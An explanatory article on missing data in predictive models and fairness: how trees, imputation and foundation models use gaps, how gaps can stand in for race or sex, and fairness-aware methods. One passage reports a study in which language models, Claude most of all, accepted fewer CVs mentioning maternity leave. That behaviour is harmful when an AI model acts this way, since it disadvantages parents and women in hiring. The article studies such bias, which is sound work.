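| With high values | 400 patients, 3% risk | 600 patients, 14.7% risk | 86.7 |
| On their own | 500 patients, 5% risk | 500 patients, 15% risk | 87.5 |

The algorithm keeps the second split, so the tree sends a patient without a cholesterol result down the same branch as a patient with high cholesterol, though a later split may separate them.

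XGBoost, one of the most widely used programs for tabular data, adds up the predictions of many small trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. To choose each split, it scans the recorded values in ascending and then descending order, placing the blanks on a different side each time, and stores the better side as the default branch for blanks. The list of inputs to such a model will show cholesterol but no missingness indicator, even though the model may use missing cholesterol values in hundreds of splits.

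Missing values also affect predictions for people whose own records are complete. Josse and colleagues consider an outcome equal to a field whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With complete data, a decision tree's best single split is at 0.5. If half the values are missing completely at random and the blanks go to the low side, their formula puts the best split at about 0.62. The blanks add people with all kinds of outcomes to the low side, and the algorithm compensates by moving more people with recorded values there. A person with a recorded value of 0.55 therefore moves from the high side to the low side because other people's values are missing.

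Some tree programs handle blanks differently. CART, a method from 1984, chooses the threshold from recorded values and then looks for a surrogate, another field that sorts people in nearly the same way. It might sort a patient without a cholesterol result by weight instead. C4.5, another older program, divides blanks between the two sides in proportion to the number of recorded values on each. Neither program uses the outcomes of people with blanks to decide where to send them. LightGBM, a newer program, also chooses the threshold from recorded values, but then sends all the blanks to whichever side gives the smaller error.

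Josse and colleagues compared these rules for gaps that are missing completely at random. MIA was always at least as accurate as LightGBM's rule and C4.5's, and surrogates were better than MIA when the two fields were closely related. So a developer who doesn't want a tree to use gaps has alternatives, and these need not reduce accuracy if other fields can stand in for the missing one. When gaps are informative, however, a tree that uses surrogates loses any accuracy the gaps would have added.

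### Filling a gap does not hide it

A model can still use gaps after imputation has filled them. Suppose a developer fills 500 missing cholesterol results with the average, 5.4137 mmol/L. Laboratories usually report one or two decimals, so none of the measured results has this value. A tree can therefore isolate the filled results with two splits, one just below 5.4137 and one just above. This probably explains why XGBoost gained little from indicators in the experiments by Van Ness and colleagues when they filled the gaps with the average. It gained more when they used a more elaborate method that gave each blank a different value.

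Josse and colleagues prove that crude filling of this kind can lead to the best possible predictions. Their Theorem 4 covers the case where only one continuous field has gaps, whether its value is missing depends only on the other fields, and the developer replaces every gap with the same constant. Given unlimited data, an algorithm that can learn any relationship then arrives at the best predictor for incomplete records. The choice of constant hardly matters, because the algorithm learns to treat it as a code for "missing". A value outside the normal range, such as −999 for cholesterol, can't be confused with a real measurement.

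The developer must fill gaps with the same constant during training and afterwards. If a bank uses the average of its past applicants during training and the average of this month's applicants afterwards, the model may no longer distinguish blanks from real values. Filling also fails when a model has learned only from complete records. Josse and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is the square of a field, plus some noise, and the field's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the field is blank, the best prediction is the average of the squares, 1/3. A model trained on complete records squares the filled-in average of 1/2 and predicts 1/4.

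*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to gaps in any number of continuous fields and to all of Rubin's mechanisms, including MNAR. It also replaces the constant with almost any smooth formula that calculates the missing value from the recorded ones. The proof treats each record as a point in a space with one dimension per field. With three fields, complete records can lie anywhere in the space. Records missing only the third field lie on a surface, because the formula calculates the third coordinate from the other two. Records missing the same two fields lie on a curve, and records missing all three fall on a single point. For almost any choice of formulas, the surfaces and curves for different masks overlap so little that an algorithm can nearly always identify from a filled record which values were missing.

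So even a careful estimate of a missing income can reveal that the applicant left the field blank. But the theorem assumes unlimited data and an algorithm powerful enough to use them. The best predictions from the filled data may jump at the surfaces where filled records lie, and a model trained on a few thousand records may not learn those jumps. The proof also doesn't cover random filling, in which the developer draws each missing value from a range of plausible ones. Values filled this way need not lie on any such surface, so they are harder to tell from real ones.

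Feng and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that filling in missing values can permanently destroy the information in the gaps, regardless of how much data there is or which classifier the developer uses. For any loss of accuracy below a third, they can construct data on which every imputation method reduces accuracy by at least that much. Their theorem also limits how much error rates can differ between groups, but the loss comes from the imputation, not from that limit.

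The two results are compatible because Feng and colleagues assume a single categorical field, while Le Morvan and colleagues assume continuous values. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and the developer fills every blank with "no", the filled answers are identical to real ones. This is the hidden missingness in the diagnosis records, where "not examined" becomes "no disease". A developer can keep the information by adding "missing" as a third category, which has the same effect as an indicator. Whether filling hides a gap therefore depends largely on the type of field, and Feng and colleagues' general warning that imputation loses the information in the mask is too strong for numerical fields.

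In theory, a model can predict well without good estimates of the missing values. In *Imputation for prediction*, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) measured how much improving those estimates helps in practice. They deleted 20% or 50% of the values in 19 datasets completely at random, the condition in which elaborate imputation should help most. They combined four imputation methods with three kinds of model, each with and without missingness indicators. Better imputation helped simple neural networks most and XGBoost hardly at all, and it helped less when the model also had indicators.

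Indicators improved predictions in these experiments even though the gaps were random and so carried no information about the outcome. This is probably because indicators let the model distinguish estimated values from recorded ones. A developer therefore cannot conclude from a gain in accuracy alone that the gaps predict the outcome, or that the model is using them as a proxy for a protected trait.

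### Repeated measurements and pretrained models

Hospital staff repeat measurements at irregular times, so a table with one row per hour is mostly blank. In 2016 Zachary Lipton and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which processes the hours in order and keeps a running summary, to recognise diagnoses in a children's intensive care unit. It did best when they filled the blanks with zeros and added indicators to mark which values were missing. For some diseases, the choice of tests was as useful for recognising the diagnosis as the results were.

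GRU-D, which Zhengping Che and colleagues introduced in the same year, also takes in the time since each field's last measurement. For a missing reading, the network uses

γ × last reading + (1 − γ) × average reading

where γ is close to 1 soon after a measurement and falls towards 0 as time passes. The network learns the speed of this decline separately for each field. If a patient's last systolic blood pressure was 150, the average is 120 and γ has fallen to 0.5, the network uses 135. It receives the mask as well, so it can learn that a long interval without a measurement has a meaning of its own, for example that the nurses were not worried.

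Many newer models of medical histories take in a list of events instead of a table, so a test that nobody ordered leaves no blank. Artem Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M, published in 2025, on such histories from UK Biobank. It predicts a person's future diagnoses from past ones and the ages at which they occurred. The researchers inserted "no event" markers at random, on average one every five years, to break up very long empty stretches. These markers don't distinguish a person who was healthy from one who was ill and never saw a doctor. If people in one group see doctors less often, such a model can learn from their shorter lists, and developers have no field to inspect for gaps.

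Developers can now make predictions from ordinary tables with foundation models, which have already been trained on a very large number of other tables. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the company Prior Labs, describes one trained only on artificial tables. A user gives it past cases together with new ones, and it returns predictions without further training. The model computes an indicator for each empty cell and joins it to the cell's value before any other processing. Prior Labs presents this as an advantage over filling the gaps beforehand, because the model can adapt its predictions to the gaps.

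The ability to use gaps probably improves accuracy. *TabPFN-3* reports better results than any competing model, including tuned ones, on TabArena, a standard benchmark for predictions from tables. But when a lender uploads a table with blanks, the model can use them even if no one at the lender decided that it should.

Imputation models can also be pretrained. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) trains separate models for different patterns of missingness, using artificial tables, and tests them on 42 real datasets with 11 patterns, 9 of them MNAR. A developer who uses one of these models still has to decide which pattern applies, and usually cannot determine this from the data.

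### Gaps in text

Language models can take in a record as text, where a gap may just be an absent line. If a patient's cholesterol is missing from a table, a developer converting the table into sentences can leave it out or write "cholesterol: not measured". Both versions contain the same medical facts, but a model may respond to them differently.

The most familiar gap in a CV is a period without a job. *Quantifying the Impact of Human Capital, Job History, and Language Factors* (2021), which analyzes a large collection of CVs, defines an employment gap as the number of months between the end of one job and the start of the next, and lists maternity leave, medical problems and imprisonment as possible causes. An employment gap differs from an empty field because the applicant may have had no job to list. In both cases, though, the reader sees only an absence and has to guess the reason,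 and some possible reasons are closely tied to sex or disability.

Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, tested how language models handled employment gaps. They took 334 real CVs from information technology, teaching and construction and made versions of each with four names, typical of Black and white men and women. To some versions they added a sentence saying that the applicant had taken two years of maternity or paternity leave to look after two children. Other versions mentioned a pregnancy or support for a political party. They then asked GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude to answer yes or no to whether each CV was appropriate for a job category. For CVs that came from that category, they compared the share of yes answers with and without the added sentence.

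None of the three models treated men and women, or Black and white applicants, significantly differently based on their names. But Claude accepted significantly fewer CVs from women who mentioned maternity leave. Across maternity leave, pregnancy and politics, most of Claude's differences exceeded the study's threshold of 15%, and many exceeded 30%. On the same measure, GPT-3.5 showed a bias only on politics, and Bard showed none. A test that changed only the names would have missed these differences. Claude was also the least accurate, with 68% of its answers correct against about 94% for the other two, so some of its differences may reflect a general sensitivity to irrelevant text.

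In the second part of the same experiment, the models summarised the CVs and then judged the summaries. GPT-3.5 mentioned the employment gap in 22.5% to 65% of its summaries, depending on the job and the applicant's name. The difference for maternity leave was no longer significant when the models judged summaries. The researchers found little evidence of bias even in summaries that kept the added statements, so omissions alone do not explain the change. They suspect that a short text makes it easier for a model to focus on qualifications. If so, the effect of a gap depends on how much else the model has to process, and a test on full CVs may not predict the results of a system that summarises them first.

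Pursuit's *When it comes to jobs, AI does not like parents* describes a similar experiment with ChatGPT. The researchers wrote strong CVs for a range of occupations, swapped men's and women's names, added a parental leave gap to half of the CVs and asked ChatGPT for ratings. They concluded that the model put parents at a disadvantage.

Both experiments included the reason for the gap. In their added sentence, Veldanda and colleagues stated that the applicant had been out of work for two years and had two small children. Claude may have reacted to either fact, so the result doesn't show how it would have treated an unexplained two-year gap.

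In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of opposite statements about candidates with employment gaps in twelve languages and recorded how strongly each model agreed or disagreed. All ten leaned towards the view that these candidates are equally capable. The statements were paired so that a model that tends to agree with everything would score near zero.

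Still, a model that describes such candidates as equally capable may rate their CVs differently. In the study by Veldanda and colleagues, Claude showed bias only when it evaluated actual applications. Nobody seems to have published a comparable screening test of the leading models of late 2026. Such a test should compare CVs with an unexplained gap, CVs that attribute the gap to parental leave, and CVs that mention children but have no gap, to show whether a model responds to the missing years or to parenthood.

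## How a gap comes to stand in for a protected trait

A blank field can raise a person's predicted risk simply because blanks are more common in a group with a higher average risk. The invented example below is small enough to check by hand.

### The loan example

A lender has records of 1,000 past applicants, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. In both groups, the chance of default depends only on existing debt, and is 4% for applicants with low debt and 20% for those with high debt. High debt is more common in group B, at 50% compared with 25% in group A. The debt field is blank for 10% of group A and 50% of group B, and within each group the blanks fall at random.

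| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| With low debt | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| With high debt | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Expected defaults | 64 (8%) | 24 (12%) | 88 (8.8%) |
| Debt field blank | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Expected defaults among those with a blank | 6.4 (8%) | 12 (12%) | 18.4 (10.2%) |

The lender trains a group-blind model on the debt field. For applicants whose debt is on file, the model predicts a default rate of 4% or 20%, which is right for both groups. For the 180 with a blank, it predicts their average default rate of 10.2%, compared with 8.8% for all applicants. Within each group, though, applicants default at the same rate with or without a blank, 8% in group A and 12% in group B.

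The 1.4 points come from the mix of people. Group B makes up 20% of all applicants but 56% of those with a blank. A blank therefore makes membership of group B more likely, which makes high debt more likely, which makes default more likely. When there are two groups and the blanks are random within each, the increase is

(share of B among blanks − share of B overall) × (default rate of B − default rate of A)

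which here is (0.556 − 0.2) × 4 points, or 1.4 points. If either factor is zero, the blank has no effect, so both the gap rates and the outcomes must differ between the groups. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) credits Martínez-Plumed and colleagues with the observation that gaps mostly occur in fields strongly correlated with protected groups, as debt is here. If that were generally true, the two conditions would often hold together. But the correlations those researchers measured between the gaps themselves and protected traits were small.

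Every applicant with a blank gets a wrong prediction. Someone with low debt gets 10.2% instead of 4%, and someone with high debt gets 10.2% instead of 20%. The overestimate affects half of the low-debt applicants in group B but only a tenth of those in group A. The underestimate favours group B, whose average prediction is 11.1%, slightly below its true default rate.

How much the blank matters also depends on what the lender does with the predictions. Suppose it rejects everyone above 10%:

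| What the lender uses for a blank | Rejected in group A | Rejected in group B |
|---|---|---|
| True debt, if the lender could find it out | 25% | 50% |
| The overall default rate, 8.8% | 22.5% | 25% |
| The default rate among blanks, 10.2% | 32.5% | 75% |

An increase of 1.4 points therefore decides the application for half of group B. With a different cut-off, it might decide nothing.

In 1,000 records, the lender could hardly tell this increase from chance, because only about 18 people with a blank field would default. In 100,000 records with the same percentages, the increase would be unmistakable. A model is therefore more likely to pick up the pattern when its training set is larger.

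### Separating the group signal from the risk signal

Now suppose that people with high debt are more inclined to leave the field blank. In group A, 5% of low-debt and 25% of high-debt applicants do so, and in group B, 30% and 70%. The overall gap rates are still 10% and 50%, but the default rates change:

| Default rate (%) | Random blanks: blank | Random blanks: on file | Debt-related blanks: blank | Debt-related blanks: on file |
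|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 7.3 |
| Group B | 12.0 | 12.0 | 15.2 | 8.8 |
| Everyone | 10.2 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 7.5 |

In both versions, the bottom row shows a higher default rate for people with a blank, and a group-blind model can learn only from that row. The versions differ in the rows above it. In the first, a blank has only a group signal, which means it predicts default only because it indicates membership in group B. In the second, it also has a risk signal, because it predicts default among people of the same group.

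The test that separates the two is whether the gap R still predicts the outcome Y once the protected trait S is held fixed. If the gap has only a group signal, then

P(Y | S, R = 1) = P(Y | S, R = 0)

for every group. A model usually has other inputs W, such as income, and the comparison then has to hold those fixed as well. Whoever runs the test needs to know each person's group, even if the model never uses it.

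Often both signals are present. In the second version of the example, the default rate among people with a blank is 5.9 points above the overall rate. Of this difference, 1.4 points come from the larger share of group B among the blanks, as before, and the rest comes from the higher default rates among people with a blank within each group. This split depends on which default rates are used to calculate the effect of group membership. The 1.4 points are based on the groups' overall rates, 8% and 12%. With the rates among people with a blank, 14% and 15.2%, the effect of group membership falls to 0.4 points. The test doesn't depend on this choice.

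Even when a missing value signals risk, the prediction can be wrong for an individual. In the second version, a low-debt applicant who forgot to fill in the field gets a predicted risk of 14.7% instead of 4%, a worse prediction than in the first version.

The test can also show a risk signal where there is none, for example when the groups are too broad. If recent immigrants within group B leave more blanks and default more often, a blank will predict default within group B, but only because applicants who leave blanks are more likely to be recent immigrants.

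Another reason is that the recorded outcome may itself depend on the gap. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) describes medical models that predict conditions, such as sepsis, defined partly by laboratory results. The models' developers count untested patients as not having the condition. This labelling makes a missing test predict good health in every group. At a Boston hospital, doctors ordered blood cultures in 10.3% of emergency visits by White patients and 9.5% of comparable visits by Black patients. The researchers warn that a model trained on such labels may underestimate Black patients' risk of serious infection.

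The test also doesn't show why people with a missing value have different outcomes. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* examines Boston intensive care records in which patients who died had more test orders than those who survived. Doctors may order more tests for sicker patients, but the paper points out that observational data alone cannot distinguish between the possible causes.

### How weak gaps add up

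The AUC measures how well a gap identifies a group. For a single missingness indicator, it equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the two gap rates, if ties count as half. A field that is blank for 30% of group B and 20% of group A gives 0.55, barely better than guessing. Some real gaps are about as weak:

| Blank field | Gap rates | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, in the loan example | B 50%, A 10% | 0.70 |
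| Second caregiver's education, in the US school survey | Under-represented minority 51.0%, White and Asian 35.8% | 0.58 |
| Blood count, in Boston emergency visits | Black 39.5%, White 30.4% | 0.55 |
| Blood count, in matched visits | Black 38.7%, White 37.0% | 0.51 |

The last two rows come from the study by Chang and colleagues, who compared 336,824 emergency visits by Black and White patients. When they matched visits by age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency), most of the difference in how often patients had a blood count disappeared. For a model that already has those four inputs, a missing blood count would add little information about race. Before matching, White patients were more likely to have a troponin test, which checks for heart damage. Afterwards, 19.3% of Black patients and 17.2% of White patients had one, so a missing result was weak evidence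 that the patient was White.

The gap in the loan example is unusually informative. If 20% of group A and 30% of group B left the debt field blank at random, a blank would add only 0.3 points to the predicted default rate.

But a record has many fields. Suppose twenty of them are each blank for 30% of group B and 20% of group A, independently of each other within each group. People in group B then average six blanks, and people in group A average four. The number of blanks identifies the group with an AUC of about 0.77. With five such fields the AUC would be 0.64, and with a hundred it would be 0.95.

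The same calculation gives each person's chance of belonging to group B, which is 20% before counting blanks. Each blank multiplies the odds by 30/20, and each completed field multiplies them by 70/80. For someone with two blanks out of twenty, the chance falls to 5%, and for someone with eight, it rises to 56%. If the default rate is 8% in group A and 12% in group B, and the lender knows nothing else, the best predictions for these two people are 8.2% and 10.3%. Predictions would stay between 8% and 12% however many fields were blank, unless blanks also predicted default among people in the same group.

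A redundant encoding is a set of inputs from which a model can infer a trait that the developer has removed. One argument is that even if each input is only slightly correlated with race, the chance of inferring race correctly can approach one as the number of inputs grows. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) trace this argument to a leading textbook on fairness in machine learning. They object that it depends on the inputs being independent, which they rarely are.

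The objection is strong for gaps. If applicants who skip one of the twenty fields skip them all, perhaps because they missed a page of the form, twenty blanks are no more informative than one and the AUC stays at 0.55. Even a modest correlation of 0.2 between any two of the indicators within each group limits the AUC for twenty fields to about 0.64 in the beta-binomial, a standard model for such clusters. Adding more fields of the same kind would not raise it much above 0.65. In the matched emergency visits, White patients had a blood count 63.0% of the time and a metabolic panel 63.2% of the time. Doctors probably order the two together, so knowing that the panel is missing would add little to knowing that the blood count is missing.

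### Race and sex in medical records

No published study appears to have tested how well a model can identify race or sex from the pattern of missing values alone. In several studies, models have identified these traits from whole records, where the effect of the gaps is hard to separate from the effect of the recorded values.

Velichkovska and colleagues come closest to isolating the gaps. They matched 844 Black and 844 White intensive care patients by age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness. Their best model distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.74, using heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. (A 2023 draft, *AI learns racial information from the values of vital signs*, lists six vital signs because it includes two measures each of blood pressure and oxygen.) Much of the signal came from the pulse oximeter, a clip-on sensor whose readings skin colour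 can affect. The AUC was 0.72 with oximeter readings, heart rate and breathing rate, and fell to 0.60 when the researchers replaced the oximeter readings with oxygen measured in arterial blood.

They then used only how often staff had measured each vital sign, not the results. The AUC was 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across the five test rounds. The researchers conclude that care practices do not contribute significantly, and suggest this may be because staff measure vital signs so routinely. Still, a single field would give an AUC of 0.57 if it were missing 14 percentage points more often for one group than the other. The study probably understates what gaps can reveal, because it left out every patient with missing data, and because matching by diagnosis and severity removed differences in care that follow from differences in illness.

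How a developer defines the mask also affects how closely it tracks a protected trait. In the intensive care records in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, Black, female and publicly insured patients had fewer test orders but nearly as wide a variety of tests. A mask that records only whether a patient ever had each test would look much the same for all groups, while an hour-by-hour mask would contain more blanks for these patients.

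Kim, Gao and Rzhetsky (2018), in *RIDDLE*, trained a neural network on the records of more than 1.5 million patients in Chicago and New York. The network used age, sex and the presence or absence of about 15,000 diagnosis codes to classify patients as White, Black, Hispanic or other, with an average AUC of 0.83. Seven of the ten most predictive codes recorded a check-up, screening, laboratory examination or counselling session rather than an illness or symptom. The absence of such a code resembles a gap, since it often means that nobody examined the patient. However, the network also used codes for illnesses, some of which, such as sickle cell disease, are much more common in some groups than in others.

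Kim and colleagues also deleted up to 30% of the codes at random, which lowered the AUC only to 0.80. The remaining codes evidently carried much of the same information, so losing some entries at random does little to hide a person's group. The result is further evidence that inputs in medical records are not independent.

*Learning and diSentangling patient static information from time-series Electronic hEalth Records (STEER)* (Liao and Voldman, 2024) used 108 series of laboratory results, vital signs and treatments from 38,766 intensive care stays in Boston. Its models distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.83, men from women with 0.86, and patients above and below the median age of 67 with 0.88. Liao and Voldman did not investigate which features of the data made this possible. Some of the signal must be physiological, since creatinine, one of the laboratory values, tends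 to be higher in men.

Liao and Voldman could also recover the traits from models they had trained for other purposes. They trained a second model to identify race from the internal numbers that a network computes while predicting death or organ failure. The second model's AUC was between 0.77 and 0.81, although the first network had never received the patients' race. Without retraining, its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.77 on records from other US hospitals. *Data Encoding For Healthcare Data Democratisation and Information Leakage Prevention* (2023) reports a similar result for sex in three intensive care databases. None of these results shows how much of the information came from recorded values and how much from gaps.

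The study by Cheng and colleagues, at Stanford and other universities, bears most directly on accumulation. They had primary care records of 7.7 million US patients and analysed the 5.2 million with a usable name and a recorded race or ethnicity. Their model started with probabilities of race based on a patient's name and neighbourhood. They then added more than 1,000 other inputs, including insurance plans, visits, vital signs, diagnoses and missingness indicators. The AUC, averaged over six racial and ethnic groups, rose only from 0.893 to 0.907. Even with every input, the model correctly classified only 44% of Black patients.

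The researchers conclude that having many inputs does not by itself reveal race, and that a few informative ones matter more. Their evidence against the textbook argument is good, but it doesn't show that gaps are harmless. They never tested the indicators on their own, and the small increase measures what the other inputs add to name and neighbourhood. A gap could be informative about race yet add nothing because a person's address already gives the same information. A lender's or hospital's model often has neither name nor exact address. When Cheng and colleagues left both out, each further set of inputs helped identify race, though never as well as names and neighbourhoods alone did.

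Adding insurance plans and yearly visit counts raised the share of American Indian and Alaska Native patients that the model recognised from 3.7% to 5.4%. The model still missed nearly all of these patients, but this was the largest relative gain for any group at any step, which suggests that contact with the health system matters.

### Recoverable does not mean used

Even if a second model can recover a trait from a record, the trait may not affect the first model's predictions. Liao and Voldman tested this indirectly by giving a model of organ failure 18 more facts about each patient, including race, sex and age. The model's error did not fall, which they take as a sign that the other data already contained the same information. But Cheng and colleagues point out that adding a trait also changes nothing if the trait is irrelevant to the outcome or affects it only through the other inputs.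 In the loan example, once debt is recorded, adding the group would not improve the predictions, even though debt identifies the group with an AUC of only about 0.63.

Research on chest X-rays supports the distinction. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) analyzes attempts to remove demographic information and reports that some models performed similarly across groups even though the groups were easy to identify from the models' internal numbers. But sometimes the information does affect predictions. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) describes an attempt to erase demographic information from such numbers. Afterward, a linear model could recover much less of it, and performance differed less between age groups. A nonlinear model could still identify patients' sex almost perfectly (AUC 0.994), so a search for group information in a mask could also miss a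 great deal if it used only a linear model.

A gap can also identify a group without affecting anyone's score. In the loan example, a random blank would do this if both groups had the same share of people with high debt.

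## Whether filling in the gaps makes a model fairer

Imputation, or filling in missing values, may not make a model fairer, although developers often treat it as a solution. It removes the blanks, but a flexible model can often still detect which values were filled in. Even when it can't, the filled values are guesses, and they can be less accurate for one group than for another.

### Measures of group fairness

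Let Ŷ be a decision, with 1 for a favourable one such as approving a loan. Let Y be the outcome, with 1 for repayment, and let S be the person's group. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the three definitions that studies of this question use most:

- Demographic parity (or statistical parity) requires the same share of favourable decisions in each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B).
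- Equalized odds requires equal shares among people with the same outcome: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = B), both for y = 1 and for y = 0.
- Equal opportunity requires this only for y = 1, which here means the people who would repay.

Researchers usually report how far apart the two sides of an equation are, so zero is best.

Suppose the lender in the loan example knew everyone's debt and rejected all applicants with high debt. It would reject 25% of group A and 50% of group B, so demographic parity fails by 25 percentage points. Equalized odds fails too, because the lender would reject 21.7% of group A and 45.5% of group B among applicants who would repay, and 62.5% and 83.3% among those who would default. Yet the predictions are calibrated, meaning that the predicted default rates of 4% for low debt and 20% for high debt are correct in both groups.

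This conflict is usually unavoidable. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), calibration and equalized odds can't both hold when the outcome is more common in one group, except under very restrictive conditions. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that unequal outcome rates also make demographic parity and equalized odds harder to reconcile. Reporting only one measure can therefore hide a loss on another, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns about fairness research in general.

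### Unequal errors in the filled values

Jeong and colleagues ask first how imputation errors differ between groups. Their Theorem 1 takes the simplest case, a single field whose gaps are random within each group (though not necessarily in the pooled population). The developer fills every gap with the constant that gives the smallest squared error among the people with gaps. The average squared errors of the two groups then differ by

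| (q_B − q_A) × (m_B − m_A)² + (v_A − v_B) |

where q is a group's share of all the gaps, m its mean and v its variance. So three things can make the errors unequal: unequal shares of gaps, unequal means and unequal variances.

In the loan example, low debt is coded as 0 and high debt as 1. Of the 180 people with a blank, 70 have high debt, so the best constant is 70/180, or 0.39. The squared error is 0.207 for group A and 0.262 for group B, so A's error minus B's is −0.056. Group A has 44% of the blanks and a mean of 0.25, and group B has 56% and a mean of 0.5, so the first part of the formula is only 0.007. The variances are 0.1875 for A and 0.25 for B, which contribute −0.0625. The difference arises mainly because debts in group B are evenly split between low and high, so any constant is a poor guess.

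Group B's larger share of the gaps helps it a little by pulling the constant towards the group's own mean. If the two groups had equal shares, the difference would be 0.0625.

A developer can't compute 0.39, because it is the average of the missing debts. The average of the recorded debts is 0.28, since group A fills in the field more often. Jeong and colleagues also suggest filling each group's gaps separately when the means differ, if that is legal and ethical. The table compares these options for a model that predicts a default rate of 4% plus 16 percentage points times the debt value, and a lender that rejects anyone with a predicted rate above 10%. Where a cell has two figures, group A's is first.

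| Value filled in | Squared error | Predicted default for a blank | Rejected | Rejected among repayers | Rejected among defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 (average recorded debt) | 0.188 / 0.298 | 8.5% | 22.5% / 25.0% | 19.6% / 22.7% | 56.3% / 41.7% |
| 0.39 (average missing debt) | 0.207 / 0.262 | 10.2% | 32.5% / 75.0% | 29.6% / 72.7% | 66.3% / 91.7% |
| 0.25 for A, 0.50 for B | 0.188 / 0.250 | 8.0% / 12.0% | 22.5% / 75.0% | 19.6% / 72.7% | 56.3% / 91.7% |

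Filling in blanks with 0.39 is more accurate overall than using 0.28, and the difference in error between the groups is half as large. But it puts everyone with a blank over the cut-off, which raises the difference in rejection rates from 2.5 to 42.5 points. Filling in blanks separately for each group gives each group its lowest possible error, but produces the largest difference in rejection rates, 52.5 points. It also makes a model that was supposed to be group-blind use group membership.

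Using 0.28 brings approvals closer to demographic parity than using true debts would, but only because the lender knows less. The lender would approve 42 of the 88 expected defaulters, compared with 28 if it knew every debt.

### When training and use differ

A model's user may not know how its developer filled the gaps. Jeong and colleagues point out that a developer may leave this out of the documentation, or withhold an average because it could leak private information about the training data. Their Theorem 2 limits the damage when gaps are random within each group:

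difference in use ≤ difference in training + K × (p_A × d_A + p_B × d_B)

The differences are between the two groups' average losses, K is the largest possible loss on one person, and p_A and p_B are the groups' gap rates. The distances d_A and d_B measure how much the distribution of filled records in use differs from the one in training, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

Suppose the developer fills blanks with 0.28 and a second lender fills them with 0.39. Each rejected repayer and each approved defaulter counts as one error, so K is 1. With 0.28, the error rate is 21.5% in group A and 27% in group B, a difference of 5.5 points. With 0.39, the rates are 29.9% and 65%, a difference of 35.1 points. Both distances are 1, because no filled record has the same value as before, so the theorem allows a difference of up to 5.5 + 60 = 65.5 points.

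The bound would be just as high if the second lender had used 0.29, even though that would not change any decisions. Jeong and colleagues prove that some data reach the bound exactly, but the bound describes the worst case and is a poor forecast.

Jeong and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that no imputation method is fair for every purpose. They call a method conformal for a class of models if the filled data allow at least one model in that class that is accurate enough and whose losses differ little enough between groups. For some data, every method that is conformal for one class fails for another. A data provider who fills the gaps before publishing a dataset therefore can't guarantee that every user will be able to train a fair model on it. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens with real data.

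### A fair tree that needs no imputation

Jeong and colleagues conclude that developers should handle gaps and fairness together, and they offer a method called Fair MIP Forest. It uses the MIA rule, by which a tree can send blanks to either side of a split. An ordinary algorithm picks one split at a time. Theirs uses mixed integer programming, a technique for optimising many linked choices at once, to choose the fields, the thresholds, the side for blanks and the predictions in the leaves. It minimises

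error + λ × group difference

where a larger λ gives fairness more weight. Finding the very best tree takes too long, so they stop after 60 seconds, train about 30 trees on different batches of data and let the majority decide.

The researchers compared Fair MIP Forest with three existing fairness algorithms, each applied after filling gaps with the average or with values from similar records. On the Florida defendant data, Fair MIP Forest was more accurate than all three at the same difference between groups in false negative rates (the share of actual positives a model misses). On the census income data, it tied with one competitor. On the US school survey, it was the most accurate when the researchers tolerated a larger difference between groups, but one competitor reached a smaller difference, close to one percentage point.

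The competitors' results depended heavily on how the gaps were filled. One fairness algorithm did much better on the defendant data when gaps were filled with averages than with values based on similar records, but on the census data it did slightly better with similar records. A developer who imputes first therefore has to test combinations of imputation method and fairness algorithm. The experiment doesn't prove that using gaps as information makes models fairer, because Fair MIP Forest differs from its competitors both in how it handles gaps and in how it searches for a model, and either difference could explain its advantage.

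### What imputation costs under a fairness limit

Feng and colleagues isolate the role of the gaps better. Their Theorem 1, on the accuracy that imputation can cost, concerns classifiers that must keep their departure from equalized odds below a chosen limit. It also relates the loss to how informative the mask was. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the mask reduces uncertainty about the outcome. In the data they construct for a loss of at least a, the mutual information is

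g(a) = −a log a − (1 − a) log(1 − a)

A loss of 10 points corresponds to a mask that carries 0.47 bits. For comparison, a yes-or-no outcome has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, and the random blank in the loan example carries about 0.0004 bits. The theorem proves that the loss can be large, but ordinary gaps may cause a much smaller one.

Feng and colleagues keep the mask by adapting three methods for linear models: plain missingness indicators, products of those indicators with recorded values, and separate models for clusters of masks. Each method prepares the data for an existing fairness algorithm. Because a cluster might contain almost nobody from one group, they allow a split only if both resulting clusters are large enough and each group's share stays within set bounds.

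FairMissBag, a method for other kinds of model, draws repeated samples from the training data, keeping the number of people in each combination of group and outcome constant. It then adds indicators of which values are missing, fills the gaps in each sample separately and trains a fair classifier on each. For a new person, it picks one classifier at random or averages the scores of all of them. If every classifier keeps the difference in error rates between groups within a given limit, picking one at random does too, because the resulting error rates are averages of the classifiers' error rates.

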